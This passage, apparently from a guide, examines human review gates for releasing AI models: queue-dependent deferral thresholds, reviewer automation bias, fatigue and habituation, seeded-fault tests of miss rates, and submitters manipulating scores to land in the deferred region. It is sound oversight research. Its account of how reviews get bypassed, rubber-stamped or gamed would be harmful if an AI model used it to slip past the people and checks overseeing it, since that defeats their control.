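When the queue is empty, a review costs 2, and the formulas for perfect reviewers give the familiar deferred region of 0.02 to 0.80. With four candidates in the queue, the average at a 20% deferral rate, a review costs 4 and the region narrows to 0.04 to 0.60.

To see how this changes the workload, suppose that on a typical day 26 of the 40 candidates fall outside the widest region. The other 14 have these probabilities of being unacceptable: 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75.

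| Already in the queue | Cost of review | Deferred region | Deferred out of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 to 0.80 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.04 to 0.60 | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.07 to 0.30 | 4 |
| 15 or more | 9.5 or more | None | 0 |

The retailer could fix the region at 0.04–0.60, which would send eight candidates a day to review, but recalculating the thresholds from the backlog each time a candidate arrives would work somewhat better. In the same queueing model, the gate would then defer about 9.2 candidates a day with a mean time of 0.42 days, because it defers more when reviewers would otherwise be idle. The total cost of errors, reviews and delay would fall by only 5%, from 35.5 a day to about 33.7, but recalculating the thresholds also protects against unexpected changes. If submissions doubled, the fixed region would send 16 candidates a day to a team that can clear 10, whereas recalculating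 would narrow the region as the queue grew.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts and similarly concludes that congestion raises the level of risk at which a check is worthwhile, so more drafts go unchecked. Since a release gate can also block candidates, congestion should make it release more of the safer ones and block more of the riskier ones.

### Learning when to defer

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best threshold depends on the current backlog. In their setting, a language model answers a stream of questions, and the system either accepts each answer or sends the question to a queue of experts. The model answers every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence. The system should defer when:

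probability that the answer is right < 1 − M(b) / cost of a wrong answer

M(b) is the price of an expert review plus the expected rise in later costs from adding one question to a backlog of b. It never falls as the backlog grows, so the threshold never rises. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a review 0.25. With no congestion, this is Chow's rule, and the system defers any answer that is less than 75% likely to be right. If the backlog raises M(b) to 0.60, it defers only answers below 40%. (M(b) also depends on how much time is left, because the model has a fixed end.)

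To use this rule, the system has to learn how often answers at each confidence level are right. It gets this information only from the questions it defers, after an expert has reviewed them. If the first few reviewed answers at one level happen to be right, a system that relies on their average accuracy will start accepting all answers at that level. It will then get no more reviews of them, so it may never correct its estimate, even if those answers are often wrong.

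The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this problem by using pessimistic accuracy estimates. It starts by treating the accuracy at every level as zero, then uses a lower confidence bound based on completed reviews. In a run of 100,000 questions, 9 right answers out of 10 give a bound of about 15%, and 90 out of 100 give about 68%. The algorithm therefore defers heavily at first, as far as the queue makes that worthwhile, and accepts more answers as reviews accumulate.

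Saketos and colleagues tested it on sets of maths and medical questions, with an expert who finished a review in 35% of rounds. They measured its extra loss compared with a rule given the true accuracies from the start. Each wrong answer added 1 to the loss, so an extra loss of 100 is equivalent to 100 more wrong answers in 100,000 questions.

| Rule | Medical questions, Qwen3-4B | Maths problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
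|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 299 |
| KL-PBD with a less cautious bound | 40 | 115 |
| Trusts the observed averages | 2,237 | 1,141 |
| Treats the share of matching answers as the accuracy | 2,579 | 102 |
| Learns, but ignores the queue | 7,611 | 23,363 |

Ignoring the queue added more cost than any other mistake in both tests. In another test on the medical questions, where reviews were immediate, rules that ignored the queue did about as well as those that took it into account. The rule that trusted observed averages was erratic. On the maths problems, its extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs and tended to be higher in runs that deferred less. Treating the share of matching answers as the accuracy worked well on the maths problems, where the two were close, but badly on the medical questions.

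The retailer would need about ten years to receive 100,000 candidates. But KL-PBD already did much better than trusting the averages in runs of 10,000 medical questions, which is about the number of candidates the retailer receives in a year. Its extra cost was 52, compared with 234. A release team can also learn from random audits of automatic decisions, though these take up the same reviewers' time.

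The experts' queue has a limited number of places, eight in these tests, and the system must accept the model's answer when the queue is full. This assumption would be dangerous in a release gate, because the gate would release doubtful candidates when its reviewers were busy.

### Reviews that come too late

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a platform that immediately keeps or removes each post and may also queue it for human review. A post attracts views only for a limited time. If one post arrives per period and each review takes two periods on average, sending every post to review makes the queue grow until nearly every review comes too late to matter. Similarly, developers may have replaced a release candidate by the time a reviewer reaches it.

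Their rule sends a post to review only if:

weight × expected harm per period × lifetime ≥ number of similar posts waiting

The expected harm is the harm expected from leaving the automatic decision in place. With a weight of 0.05, an expected harm of 0.5 per period and a lifetime of 400 periods, their product is 10, so the post joins the queue if no more than 10 similar posts are waiting.

In a simulation where the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, this rule stayed close to an idealised benchmark, and rules that didn't account for the queue did much worse. One of those rules adjusted to the expected arrivals and staffing in each period, but not to the number of posts waiting. A team that plans its thresholds around a staff rota could have the same problem.

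Lykouris and Weng also show how a busy queue can hide a whole class of errors. In their example, text posts fill the queue before any videos arrive, and reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue. They never reach a video, so the platform keeps them all, although 95% are harmful. Their solution is a one-place priority queue reserved for types of post that the system knows too little about. A release team could likewise reserve a review slot for unfamiliar types of candidate.

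### Sharing the work among reviewers

A total of 10 reviews a day may hide large differences between reviewers. Suppose reviewer A is 95% likely to be right about each of two candidates, while B is 90% likely to be right about the first and 60% about the second. Each has time to review one. If the team gives the first candidate to A because A is better, B gets the second, and the expected number of right decisions is 1.55. Swapping the assignments raises that number to 1.85.

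*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for batches of cases, such as one day's work, with a limit on how many each reviewer can take. A model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, giving more weight to costly errors, and a solver then assigns the whole batch at once. In tests on bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, this cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six settings, it clearly beat giving each case to the best reviewer with time left, but in the sixth it did no better than random assignment. The method can also give the hardest cases to the best reviewers, who then look worse than their colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some random cases so that managers can compare reviewers fairly.

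The team must also decide which candidates to send to reviewers. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that a person with limited time should get the cases where they improve most on the machine. These need not be the cases where the machine is least certain. For example, a review raises the chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points if the gate is 60% likely to be right and the reviewer 65%, but by 19 points if the gate is 80% likely to be right and the reviewer 99%.

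Because the retailer's reviewers are perfect, the benefit of a review equals the expected cost of the best automatic verdict. If reviews differ in length, the team should rank candidates by benefit per hour. A six-hour review at p = 0.10 saves 9, or 1.5 an hour. A two-hour review at p = 0.40 saves 6, or 3 an hour, so it should come first.

The team can't rank candidates that haven't arrived yet. Wu and colleagues address this problem by setting a penalty for assigning a case to each reviewer. The penalty rises when the reviewer gets a case and falls when the case goes elsewhere. For a target share of 20%, each rise is four times as large as each fall, so the penalty stays level on average when the reviewer gets one case in five. The team can also collect cases and assign them in batches. In one test, batches of 100 reduced errors slightly compared with assigning cases one at a time, but early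 cases had to wait for the batch to fill.

### When demand exceeds capacity

Without an adjustment for the queue, the retailer's gate would defer all 14 borderline candidates a day. To keep the mean time at half a day, it can defer only eight. The table compares the expected daily errors and costs of different ways to handle the other six.

| Response | False releases | False blocks | Cost | Who bears the risk |
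|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the last six to arrive | 1.5 | 0 | 150 | Users |
| Block the last six to arrive | 0 | 4.5 | 45 | Submitters |
| Release the six with the lowest p | 0.29 | 0 | 29 | Users |
| Block the six with the highest p | 0 | 3.05 | 30.5 | Submitters |
| Rank by benefit and review the top eight | 0.10 | 0.95 | 19.5 | Users and submitters |
| Add six reviews a day | 0 | 0 | 12 | The retailer, which pays for them |
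| Accept only 23 submissions a day | 0 | 0 | Depends on the delay | Submitters, and users waiting for improvements |

Releasing whatever arrives after the queue fills is by far the worst response, because it ignores the evidence the gate already has. Of the responses that need neither more reviewers nor fewer submissions, ranking by benefit has the lowest loss. It releases the three candidates at 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04 and blocks the three at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75. Setting the penalty for each review just above 4 gives the same result.

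These totals don't show who gains and who loses. Releasing the six safest candidates costs about as much as blocking the six riskiest. But a false release harms customers who had no say in the decision, while a false block mostly harms the team that submitted the candidate. The retailer may therefore reasonably prefer to block even when releasing is slightly cheaper.

Adding reviewers costs even less in this example. The 12 consists of 9 for reviewers' time and 3 for extra waiting. But new reviewers need training, and the calculation assumes they are as good as the existing ones. A larger team can also work closer to its capacity. With 14 deferrals a day and capacity for 16, the mean time is still half a day, although reviewers are busy 87.5% of the time instead of 80%.

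Limiting submissions works best when many candidates are near-copies. If a fine-tuning job produces three similar checkpoints, its developers can choose one to submit. When the candidates are not near-copies, developers may respond to a quota by putting more changes into each candidate, which makes it harder to review and more likely to contain a fault.

### Holding candidates when the queue is full

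A cautious team might hold every deferred candidate until a reviewer is free, however long that takes. A hold is temporary, unlike a block, and the current version stays in use in the meantime. For releases that a person must approve, such as a frontier model or published weights, holding is the only acceptable rule, because the reviewers' workload doesn't affect how much harm the model could do.

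A routine release is worth holding only for a limited time. At p = 0.10, the best automatic verdict has an expected loss of 9. If review adds 1.5 in reviewers' time and each day of waiting adds 1, holding the candidate is worthwhile for up to 7.5 days, not counting the delay to others. At p = 0.03, releasing has an expected loss of 3, so the limit is 1.5 days. After that, the gate should fall back on the verdict with the lowest expected loss, which is to block the first candidate and release the second. An urgent repair needs a much shorter limit or a separate queue.

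Holding can deal with a temporary surge, though slowly, but not with a permanent overload. If 22 extra candidates arrive on one day, the retailer's reviewers need about 11 working days to clear them, because they can review only two more than the usual eight a day. If the gate instead keeps deferring 14 candidates a day, the backlog grows by four a day, and after 20 working days a new candidate waits eight days.

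In the fraud study, Alves and colleagues also tested a rule that rejected every flagged application, which gives some idea of what happens if a hold in effect becomes a refusal. In one setting, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false rejection, this rule cost only 22% more than their method. In another, where the ratio was 3.5, it cost more than five times as much as their method. Holding by default is therefore much easier to defend when a false release is far worse than a false block.

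Long holds also give people a reason to bypass the gate. A manager may grant an exception, or a team may label an ordinary update as an urgent repair. None of these queueing models includes this, but a rough calculation suggests that even a little of it matters. Suppose a hold lasts three days, so that waiting and review together cost 4.5. For the 14 borderline candidates, the best automatic verdict costs 5.5 on average, and releasing one without review costs about 25. Holding then has a lower average cost only if fewer than about 5% of held candidates are released without review.

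That figure assumes people bypass the gate with candidates of average risk. The team can tolerate more bypasses if people use them only for candidates they have good reason to trust, but the candidates may be riskier than average if people bypass the gate mainly under deadline pressure. The team should log every bypass and have someone review the candidate afterwards, while there may still be time to withdraw it.

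## Keeping human review from becoming automatic approval

The queueing calculations assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. If reviewers instead approve everything they receive, deferring a candidate still leads to its release, but takes longer and costs more. At p = 0.10, deferral then costs the retailer 12 on average, compared with 10 for releasing the candidate immediately and 9 for blocking it.

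The team can check for automatic approval by comparing reviewers' approval rate with the gate's own estimates. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove the problem exists, since most deferred candidates may be acceptable. The eight candidates that the retailer defers on a typical day have an average p of about 0.17. If those estimates are accurate, about 17 of every 100 deferred candidates are unacceptable. Reviewers who block only two of the 100 must have missed at least 15 of the 17, or at least 88%.

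### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for this bias. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

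Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it would do so at work. Sánchez also describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A gate that highlights four failed conversations may likewise make a reviewer less likely to find a fault that the gate's tests missed.

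Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. A reviewer who has approved 50 harmless candidates may look less closely at the next one. Habituation is hard to isolate in an experiment because people also speed up as they learn a task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The average time per figure fell from 71 seconds for the first three to 48 seconds for the rest.

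This drop doesn't establish that anyone became careless. Some participants, chosen at random, saw three correct figures first and others saw three wrong ones, and the two groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. A short run of good results did not make people less careful. But the test had only ten items, and habituation in a release team would develop over months.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. About 1% of the scans read in that period, including the added ones, had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, half of which showed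 cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary screening.

The two settings differed in other ways too, since the second was obviously an experiment. But people missed more when they believed the patients were real, even though one would expect them to try harder then. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

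About one candidate in six in the retailer's deferred queue is unacceptable, a much higher rate than that of cancer in screening. Within a candidate, however, faults can be very rare. If a reviewer reads 400 conversations and two are harmful, the prevalence is 0.5%.

### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

The most direct field evidence on approval by habit comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews of code changes that AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to public projects in 2025. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such changes, and divides each person's reviews into tenths from earliest to latest.

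| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without giving a verdict, so even the most experienced reviewers were far from approving everything. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

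Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, because approvals rose while comments fell by 22%. The changes did not get smaller. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general either, since the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Alternatively, the agents' code may have improved, and reviewers may have been right to trust it more. All four main agents received updates during the year. Approval rose for their code but not for human code, as would be expected if only the agents improved. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The study found that people whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most, but an approval usually needs fewer comments than a refusal, so this link would appear under either explanation.

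One result favours habituation over better code as the explanation. Approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas better code would reach every reviewer at about the same time. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the effects of experience and date with much confidence.

The study can't settle the question because it has no measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could have other engineers grade a random mix of early and late submissions without knowing the dates or verdicts, then compare the share of faulty submissions that reviewers approved in each period. The answer matters to a release team because better candidates would justify fewer reviews, whereas habituation would mean the existing reviews catch fewer faults than they used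 to.

### Reviewers who tire

Reviewers may also get worse within a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions an AI agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying code. An automated guard allows the actions it scores as low-risk and sends the rest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of stopping a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it levels off at 20% at the 65th.

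When the guard sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% at the best setting, which sent 64% of the actions to review. Sending more would have exhausted the reviewer, and sending fewer would have let the guard allow too many dangerous actions by itself.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people. The result depends on that assumption, since a reviewer who never tired would stop every dangerous action if the guard sent them all. Both failure rates are high partly because Turan chose mostly difficult actions.

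If reviewers tire, the gate could account for this when deciding what to defer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that counts how many cases a person has handled in the current session. It learns by trial and reward whether to send each case to the person or let a classifier decide. The researchers simulated people whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. On one set of images, it started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100% and eventually fell to between 40% and 50%.

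On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate at every level of coverage than methods that assume constant human performance. However, the simulated people in the tests followed the same general curve as those in training. The study is good evidence that tracking workload helps if people tire in this way, but it doesn't show that real people do.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were right, rather than assuming their accuracy follows a set curve over time. It can therefore also respond when a reviewer's accuracy recovers, such as after lunch. The system beat standard methods in tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real image annotators. A release team would have trouble copying it, because the team may not learn for months whether an approval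 was right.

Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. Their false alarms rose, so tired reviewers don't always drift towards approval. Until a team has measured how fatigue affects its own reviewers, a simple daily limit for each person is probably more sensible than a fatigue model.

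### What a high miss rate does to the deferred region

The threshold formulas for fallible reviewers show how much a given miss rate matters. The table uses the retailer's costs and a 10% false-block rate, and excludes queueing costs. The last column applies each region to the 14 borderline candidates that arrive on a typical day.

| Miss rate | Deferred region | Deferred out of the 14 |
|---|---|---|
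| 0% | 0.030 to 0.78 | 14 |
| 12% | 0.034 to 0.33 | 8 |
| 30% | 0.042 to 0.18 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.059 to 0.12 | 3 |
| 54% | 0.064 to 0.11 | 2 |
| 68% or more | None | 0 |

At a miss rate of 50%, reviewers see only three of the 14 candidates. The gate releases four of the other 11 and blocks seven, so much of the harm from poor review falls on submitters. If reviewers were missing faults because they had too much to read, their miss rate should fall when they review three candidates a day instead of 14, and the team can then widen the region again. The team should therefore measure the miss rate again after any large change in workload.

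### Measuring the miss rate

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers approve unacceptable candidates is a seeded test, in which the team deliberately adds some to the review queue. If reviewers approve 6 of 20 seeded candidates, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 54%. According to the table, the right block threshold could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.11 across that interval. The retailer should still defer to reviewers, because even 54% is below the 68% miss rate at which it should stop. With 60 seeded candidates and 18 misses, the interval would narrow to about 19% to 43%.

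The mammography study by Evans and colleagues is a good model. The planted scans had fictitious names and plausible histories, and no radiologist reported recognising one. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. A release team can do the same in four steps:

1. Collect past candidates that turned out to be unacceptable, or add a fault to an acceptable one, for example by fine-tuning it on conversations that give out customers' addresses.
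2. Run each one through the gate and keep those that it defers, since reviewers never see the others.
3. Add them to the queue slowly, with ordinary names and records, and make sure that the system cannot release them whatever the reviewer decides.
4. Tell the reviewer the result afterwards, and record which conversations they opened.

If the retailer seeded two candidates a week, it would have 20 after ten weeks. Seeding at this rate would raise the mean time to a decision from 0.5 to about 0.63 days. The team should also seed some candidates it knows are acceptable, because the formulas also use the false-block rate.

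The choice of faults can greatly change the result. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of simple spelling errors in the figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. A team that seeds only obvious faults will overrate its reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may differ, but a release team should include omissions too, such as a test record with no conversations about refunds.

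The record of opened conversations helps explain why reviewers missed a fault. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one figure in each draft report caught a third of the planted errors, and one that could look up nine caught all of them. The missed errors were all in figures the reviewer had not looked up. If the retailer's reviewers never open the conversation containing the fault, they need more time or a better selection of conversations. If they open it and approve the release anyway, they need a clearer definition of what is unacceptable.

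A blind second review measures how well reviewers catch faults in real candidates. A second person reviews a random sample of the deferred candidates without knowing the gate's score or the first reviewer's verdict. The team then counts the faults that the second reviewer found but the first missed.

This method underestimates the miss rate when both reviewers overlook the same faults. Suppose 20 candidates are unacceptable. Eight have obvious faults that everyone finds, and 12 have subtle faults that each reviewer finds half the time. On average, each reviewer misses six of the 20, or 30%. The second reviewer finds 14, and the first missed three of those 14, so the estimated miss rate is 21%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier search experiments in which two people tended to miss the same targets.

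Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a fault. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but some apparent misses will be disputes about how much risk is acceptable. The team should settle those disputes using its written definition before counting them as misses.

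Finally, the team can watch its ordinary records for signs of falling effort, such as fewer comments per review, fewer conversations opened, or a rising approval rate while the gate's estimates stay the same. These signs are easy to collect, but as the code study shows, they can have other causes. Time spent is a particularly weak signal. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, its raw correlation with accuracy was below 0.04, although slower participants were more accurate after adjustment for other factors.

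Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that monitoring reviewers' effort is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to improve whatever is measured. Reviewers who know the team counts comments can easily write more of them. It is better to treat a drop in measured effort as a reason to run more seeded tests than as proof of poor review.

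A long run of approvals can serve as a similar trigger. If 17% of deferred candidates are unacceptable, and a reviewer misses 30% of those and wrongly blocks 10% of the acceptable ones, the reviewer blocks about one candidate in five. The chance of that reviewer approving all the candidates in a given set of 20 is then only about 1%.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The remedy with the best experimental support is to make reviewers record a verdict before they see the gate's score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this order reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations, but people who judge first can still be swayed by wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged tissue images and then saw an AI system's estimate. Over 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to overturn a correct judgement 38 times and to correct a wrong one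 29 times. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared military cadets with the general public, the rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates alone don't show how much judging first helped, because that requires a comparison with people who saw the advice from the start.

For the retailer, this means a reviewer reads a sample of conversations and records a provisional verdict before seeing p and the list of failed tests. The reviewer may then change the verdict, but the system keeps both versions. If the second verdicts catch more seeded faults than the first, the score is helping. The reviewer will still know that the gate's result was uncertain, because the gate deferred the candidate. The team should also be careful with written explanations of the score. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance,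 but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the failed conversation is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph about it.

Experiments also support making faults more common in the queue, but this changes reviewers' caution more than their skill. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe compared double reading with single reading in which planted targets raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The planted targets increased both detections and false alarms, with no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe therefore advised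 against a clinical trial.

A release team might still welcome this change, because a false release costs the retailer ten times as much as a false block. If its reviewers shifted as the radiologists did, the miss rate would fall from 30% to 12% and the false-block rate would rise from 20% to 27%. Review would then cost less overall than before for any candidate with p above about 0.04, which covers nearly all the candidates worth deferring. Two seeded candidates a week are too few to cause such a shift, so they are mainly useful for measurement. A short practice session with many faults and immediate feedback would be closer to what worked in the experiments.

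Deferring fewer candidates is easy, but the evidence for it comes mostly from simulations. The choice of which deferrals to give up also matters, because it changes the share of unacceptable candidates that reviewers see. About 25% of the 14 borderline candidates are unacceptable on average. If the gate releases the three safest itself, the share among the rest rises to 31%. If it instead blocks the three riskiest, the share falls to 13%. Nobody seems to have tested whether a difference of this size affects the miss rate, but the possibility is a reason to repeat the seeded test after moving the block threshold.

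Only indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to give a written reason for approval. When Beck and colleagues required people to enter the correct value after rejecting a figure, people rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. A form that demands an explanation only for a block will probably also push reviewers towards approval, so it should require at least as much explanation for an approval. Because reviewers can paste in a stock sentence as their reason, it is better to ask which conversations they read and what finding would have led them to block.

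Such a record might also make reviewers feel more responsible. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that a sense of accountability can reduce automation bias, though this was advice rather than a tested result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of the bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating roles so that the reviewer doesn't benefit from the release. They don't offer an experiment on this, but separating roles takes little effort in a large team and removes an obvious reason to approve. If every qualified reviewer on a small team is also waiting for the release, the team could borrow one from another product.

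There is less evidence for rotating reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues and the code study both propose it, but neither tested it. The code study also gives some reason to doubt that moving reviewers to a different product would help. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by 9 to 10 percentage points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin, so if this was habituation, it was not specific to one agent. Time away from reviewing might help, but the replacements will be less experienced, and in the mammography experiment wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers most.

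Training and bonuses look weaker still. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received sound advice from a language model scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop bad advice from lowering the doctors' scores. In the study by Beck and colleagues, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, though a larger bonus might work better.

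If the miss rate stays above 68% after all this, the retailer can stop sending routine candidates to human reviewers. Releases that a person must approve, such as the first version of a chatbot that can issue refunds, should wait until the team has reviewers who can pass the seeded test.

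## When submitters aim for the deferred region

A seeded test measures how reviewers handle the candidates they receive today. If reviewers approve many unacceptable candidates, submitters have a reason to send more of them, and past candidates become a poor guide to new ones. The team therefore has to consider how submitters will respond to the gate's rule.

### Who gains from an uncertain verdict

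A team facing a deadline usually prefers a deferral to a block, because a reviewer may still approve the candidate. Even an honest team may fix just enough faults to avoid a block and leave the rest to the reviewer's judgement.

An outside submitter, such as a customer of a fine-tuning service, has a similar motive and often less to lose, because the service shares the blame if the model harms someone and the customer may not care much about its reputation with the reviewers.

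The gate's owner can also gain from uncertainty. Blocking a submission requires a reason that the submitter can dispute, whereas the owner can defer it on doubt alone. A platform that wants to keep out a competitor's product could leave it waiting for review and never formally refuse it.

A gate can prompt useful changes, as when a citation threshold leads a team to add missing citations. The problem is changes that raise a candidate's score without improving the candidate. Research on strategic classification studies how to set a rule when people can make such changes with some effort or expense.

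### A model of submitters who respond to the rule

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds deferral to this kind of model. The gate's owner first announces a rule. Each submitter then decides whether to spend resources to change the score the gate sees, without changing the candidate itself. A release is worth 1 to the submitter, and a block or deferral is worth 0. The owner loses 1 for each wrong verdict and c for each deferral.

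They prove that the option to defer never leaves the owner worse off if the owner uses it optimally. This is because the owner can choose never to defer, and submitters then behave exactly as they would if the option didn't exist. They also show that, if the gate's verdicts are informative, an owner who expects manipulation should defer at least as much as one who doesn't. In their simulations, the best deferred region was consistently wider when submitters manipulated their scores.

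In the paper's main example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and candidates with true scores above 0 are acceptable. A submitter gains 1 from a release and loses d² by changing a score by a distance d, so nobody changes a score by more than 1. Without deferral, the gate releases every candidate that scores 0 or more. Submitters whose candidates have true scores between −1 and 0 all raise those scores to 0, so the gate wrongly releases 25% of all candidates.

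If the owner's loss from a deferral, c, is less than 0.5, the best rule is to defer everything between −1 and 1. Submitters with unacceptable candidates would now have to spend more than a release is worth to reach 1, so none of them try. Submitters with true scores between 0 and 1 do move up to 1, and the gate correctly releases their candidates. The owner's average loss falls from 0.25 to c/4, which is 0.05 if c is 0.2. However, the submitters who move up already had acceptable candidates, and they spend an average of a third of the value of a release to prove it.

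Deterrence depends on how difficult manipulation is. When submitters can profitably shift a candidate's score by up to 2 points, deferral always reduces manipulation of unacceptable candidates. If they can shift it by 3 points and deferral takes few resources, the share of all submitters who manipulate such candidates falls from half to a quarter. But those who still manipulate make larger changes, so the total amount of manipulation rises by 25%. Beyond 4 points, every submitter can reach any release threshold, so deferral deters nobody.

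The deterrence in this example comes from the higher release threshold. A gate that released at 1 and blocked everything below would discourage the same submitters and make no errors, since everyone with an acceptable candidate would still move up to 1. Alkarmi and colleagues exclude this rule by fixing the classifier's cut-off at 0. Deferral is more useful if some honest submitters don't adjust their scores, because reviewers can then approve acceptable candidates that a stricter gate would block.

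### When reviewers approve deferred candidates

The model assumes that a deferred submitter gains nothing, but in a real release process reviewers approve some deferred candidates, often many. The following extension, which is not in the paper, keeps the deferred region from −1 to 1 and the same costs, but lets reviewers approve each deferred candidate with probability q.

If q is 0, a submitter with a true score of −1.5 stays put and the gate blocks the candidate, because only a score of 1 would help and reaching it would cost 6.25. If q is 0.8, the submitter can move to −1, the edge of the deferred region, at a cost of 0.25 and expect to gain 0.8, so lenient review gives the submitter a reason to aim for that region.

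In general, a submitter below −1 moves to the edge if the distance is less than √q. When approval is likely, fewer submitters already in the region work to reach a clear pass at 1, so more stay in the queue. The table gives the results as shares of all candidates.

| Approval probability q | Unacceptable candidates moved into the region | All deferred candidates | False releases |
|---|---|---|---|
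| 0 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 39% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 50% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 61% | 38% |

Once q is above about 0.57, false releases exceed the 25% that the gate would make without deferral. The theorem still holds, because an owner who knew q could choose a different region or none. But an owner who sets the region assuming that submitters gain nothing from deferral can do worse than with no deferral.

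Reviewers who look carefully will approve acceptable candidates more often than unacceptable ones. An unacceptable candidate's chance of approval in review is then the reviewers' miss rate. At the retailer's assumed miss rate of 30%, the submitter at −1.5 still benefits slightly, because it gives up 0.25 for an expected gain of 0.30. Better review therefore catches more of the bad candidates and also leads submitters to send fewer of them.

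### Trying again

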